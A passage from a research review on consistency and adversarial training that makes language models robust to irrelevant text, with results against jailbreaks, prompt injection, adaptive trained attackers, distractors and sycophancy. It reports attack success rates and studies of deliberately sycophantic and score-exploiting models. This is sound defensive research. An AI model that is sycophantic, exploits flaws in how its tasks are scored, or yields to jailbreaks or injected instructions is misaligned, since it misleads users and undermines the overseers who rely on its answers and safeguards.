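| with ACT | 56.3% | 38.7% | 94.2% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, untrained | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| with BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| with ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |

BCT stopped far more jailbreaks, but on Gemini it also caused many more refusals of harmless requests. Those two test sets contain only 86 and 105 prompts, so differences of a few points mean little. Some milder BCT settings improved Gemini's safety less but caused fewer needless refusals, and Irpan's group expect adding ordinary training examples of harmless requests to help too.

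The two forms change a model differently. On Gemma 3 4B, BCT moved the activations for the two prompts further apart, while ACT hardly raised the probability of the target answers. Using both on Gemini gave almost the same results as BCT alone, possibly because ACT's loss had a very small weight.

### Attackers that adapt

A defence tested only on a fixed set of jailbreaks can look stronger than it is, as happened with many image classifiers tested on standard attacks. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) therefore trained a separate small language model to attack each defended model. They gave BCT and ACT identical training pairs and compared them on five reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. They studied both jailbreaks and prompt injection, where the data a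 model processes contain an instruction from someone other than the user.

Both defences mostly worked well against fixed attacks. Trained attackers succeeded against undefended models almost every time, and ACT usually resisted them better than BCT. For GPT-OSS-20B, the better defence against injection depended on the attack. On one fixed set of injections, attacks succeeded 4.4% of the time after BCT and 29.6% after ACT. With the trained attacker, which had eight attempts at each example, the rates were 57.4% after BCT and 37.0% after ACT. BCT did better against injection on Phi-4-reasoning but lowered accuracy on clean tasks, and neither defence protected Gemma-4-E4B. Against jailbreaks, ACT cut the trained attacker's success to nearly zero on three of the five models, but lowered MMLU accuracy by a few points.

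Shah's group suggest that BCT teaches a model to pair safe answers with safe reasoning, whereas ACT takes effect just before the reasoning starts. To test this, they replaced the defended model's chain of thought with the undefended model's reasoning in favour of complying. Models trained with BCT often complied, while those trained with ACT still tended to refuse.

This reverses the ranking that Irpan's group found for jailbreaks. But besides facing a different attacker, Shah's group used reasoning models and far fewer training pairs, and added a term to keep the model's behaviour on harmless prompts from changing. Both studies trained on a fixed set of wrapped prompts. Training against the adaptive attacker over repeated rounds would be closer to adversarial training, but neither study tried it.

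The best place to apply the penalty also depends on where the failure appears. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) adds two more internal penalties, one on the hidden units inside each layer and one on attention, which determines how much each token draws on the others. Both did much better than BCT on sycophancy. But the results were different for some Gemma models that produce increasingly distressed text when a user keeps rejecting their answers. BCT nearly eliminated this problem, while all three internal penalties made it worse. The distress develops over the model's replies, and a penalty on the prompt's activations affects those only indirectly.

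### When the clean answer is wrong

Unlike adversarial training, consistency training doesn't need the correct answers, but a model that answers the clean prompt wrongly learns to give the same wrong answer when the prompt contains irrelevant text.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested this on models they had deliberately trained to behave badly. To make models sycophantic, they fine-tuned them on arithmetic problems where the user's proposed answer is always correct and the model confirms it. The models then confirmed wrong answers too. Applying ACT afterwards raised the rate of sycophancy by 18.8 percentage points on average and lowered it in only 2 of 20 runs. BCT raised it by 10 points, but this increase was not statistically significant.

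Africa and Mani attribute the conflict with Irpan's results to how the models behaved before training. Irpan's models usually gave sound answers to clean prompts, while Africa and Mani's were often sycophantic even on clean prompts. The outcome also depended on which behaviour the training targeted. In models trained to exploit flaws in how a task is scored, ACT cut that behaviour by 55 points and BCT by 49. Africa and Mani suggest that exploiting such flaws is brittle and varies from prompt to prompt, whereas agreeing with the user is a stable strategy that persists when the wording changes.

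### Distracting sentences

Irrelevant text can lower a language model's accuracy even when no attacker put it there. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023) found that adding irrelevant sentences to school maths problems caused errors, and that including such sentences in the prompt's worked examples was enough to reduce those errors. *Cutting Through the Noise* (2024) found that irrelevant quantities lowered accuracy by about 26% in relative terms, and that fine-tuning on problems containing them raised accuracy by about 8%.

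Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, examined how well such fine-tuning generalises. They generated problems from graphs of related quantities, which let them add distractors without changing the solution. They then trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on 30,000 problems of up to 15 steps. The table gives the share of solutions with every step correct.

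| Training problems | Up to 15 steps, with distractors | 16–22 steps, with distractors | Up to 15 steps, none | 16–22 steps, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No distractors | 35.9% | 13.2% | 82.0% | 17.1% |
| Few distractors | 64.8% | 6.9% | 67.3% | 7.1% |
| Many distractors | 78.0% | 18.6% | 82.3% | 19.9% |

Training with many distractors more than doubled accuracy on distracting problems of familiar length without reducing accuracy on clean ones. On longer problems the gain was small, and training with only a few distractors gave lower accuracy than training with none. The longer problems contained the same kind of distractor, so the experiment did not test whether this training helps against new kinds.

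*Seirênes* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests new kinds of irrelevant text and uses adversarial training in the full sense. One model plays two roles. The adversary writes a misleading hint for a maths problem, and the solver tries the problem with and without the hint. The adversary's reward is the fall in the solver's success rate. If the solver gets 7 of 8 attempts right without the hint and 2 of 8 with it, the reward is 0.625. The solver learns from both sets of attempts, and the hints keep changing as it improves. Fixed hints helped less, even when a stronger model wrote them.

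The researchers then tested a four-billion-parameter model on distractions unlike its training hints and found that the protection carried over to some but not all of them. Distracting text added to MMLU questions lowered the original model's accuracy by 9.4 points and the trained model's by 4.9. On OpenBookQA, the loss fell from 19.0 points to 16.2. Irrelevant sentences in school maths problems lowered accuracy by about 3 points both before and after training.

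Training against hints also raised average accuracy on seven ordinary maths benchmarks from 47.8% to 58.0%, compared with 52.1% for standard reinforcement learning on the same budget. The loss of clean accuracy seen with images did not occur here, probably because a misleading hint contains nothing needed to solve the problem.

Supervised fine-tuning on examples with distracting text can make a language model worse at handling such text. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, added distractors to 11 benchmarks. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell from 77.8 to 70.8 with a random document in the prompt, and to 48.0 with text written to resemble the question's subject. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, scored 24.6 with the second kind of distractor. Supervised fine-tuning lowered this score to 16.7 and made the model lose other abilities, while reinforcement learning that rewarded correct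 answers raised it to 31.5. Adding a reward for identifying the helpful information raised it to 33.4.

*Back to the Question* (2026) applies an explicit penalty to models that handle both images and text. It penalises differences between the probabilities a model gives to every answer option with and without distractors. In one set of tests, this raised accuracy by 15 to 17 points. The gain hardly varied with the number of distractors. A method that only defended against distraction should help most when there are most distractors, so part of the gain may reflect better answering in general.

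### No exact worst case

Text has no counterpart to the dual-norm formula for linear models, and no natural ε to limit the size of a change. Adding the word "not" can reverse the correct answer to a question, while adding a page of story around a request may leave the correct response unchanged. Adversarial training must therefore search through possible texts for the inner maximum, with no guarantee of finding the worst one.

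Driving a consistency penalty to zero doesn't guarantee that the model will ignore irrelevant text either, because the penalty covers only the wrappings in the training data. With ACT, the penalty also applies only to activations in the prompt, so the model can still draw on the irrelevant text while writing its answer. Irpan's group think this partly explains why overwriting the activations left 14% of answers wrong.

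Training on regenerated distractions is better justified when a program can check the answers, as in maths, because the correct answers then come from outside the model and the distractions are updated as the model changes. When no such check exists, consistency training is a reasonable substitute if the model already behaves well on clean prompts. BCT has better results against known jailbreaks of ordinary models, and ACT has better results against adaptive attackers on reasoning models.

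### Who decides what is irrelevant

All these methods need someone to decide which text should not matter. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that people still choose the clean prompts, the ways of wrapping them and the filters that remove bad answers to the clean prompts. These choices serve the same purpose as hand-drawn masks on images, but irrelevant text is harder to identify because the same sentence can be irrelevant to one question and essential to another.

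One of Africa and Mani's training pairs shows the difficulty. In the clean prompt, a user asks whether to do anything with a small emergency fund. The wrapped prompt adds that the user is willing to take significant risks for higher returns, and training teaches the model to ignore this. That may prevent reckless advice, but a financial adviser would normally want to know a client's attitude to risk.

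Surface cues aren't enough to tell whether text in a prompt is relevant. The distractors in *DAGGER* (2026) are quantities of the same kind of object that a maths problem asks about, but they are attached to other people or places, so a model has to work through the problem to find that they are irrelevant. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) studies documents that contain leftover editorial comments and copied conversations. These look like instructions, but the user wants the model to process them as text, not obey them. The same comment would be a real instruction if the user typed it, so its relevance depends on who wrote it and why.

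A wrong choice of what to treat as irrelevant can weaken a model elsewhere. When Gautam and colleagues used BCT to keep Gemma 3 27B calm under repeated rejection, the share of jailbreaks that worked rose from 49% to 87%. They suggest that the model had learned to stay engaged under pressure, which is appropriate when a user rejects a good answer but not when a user presses a harmful request.
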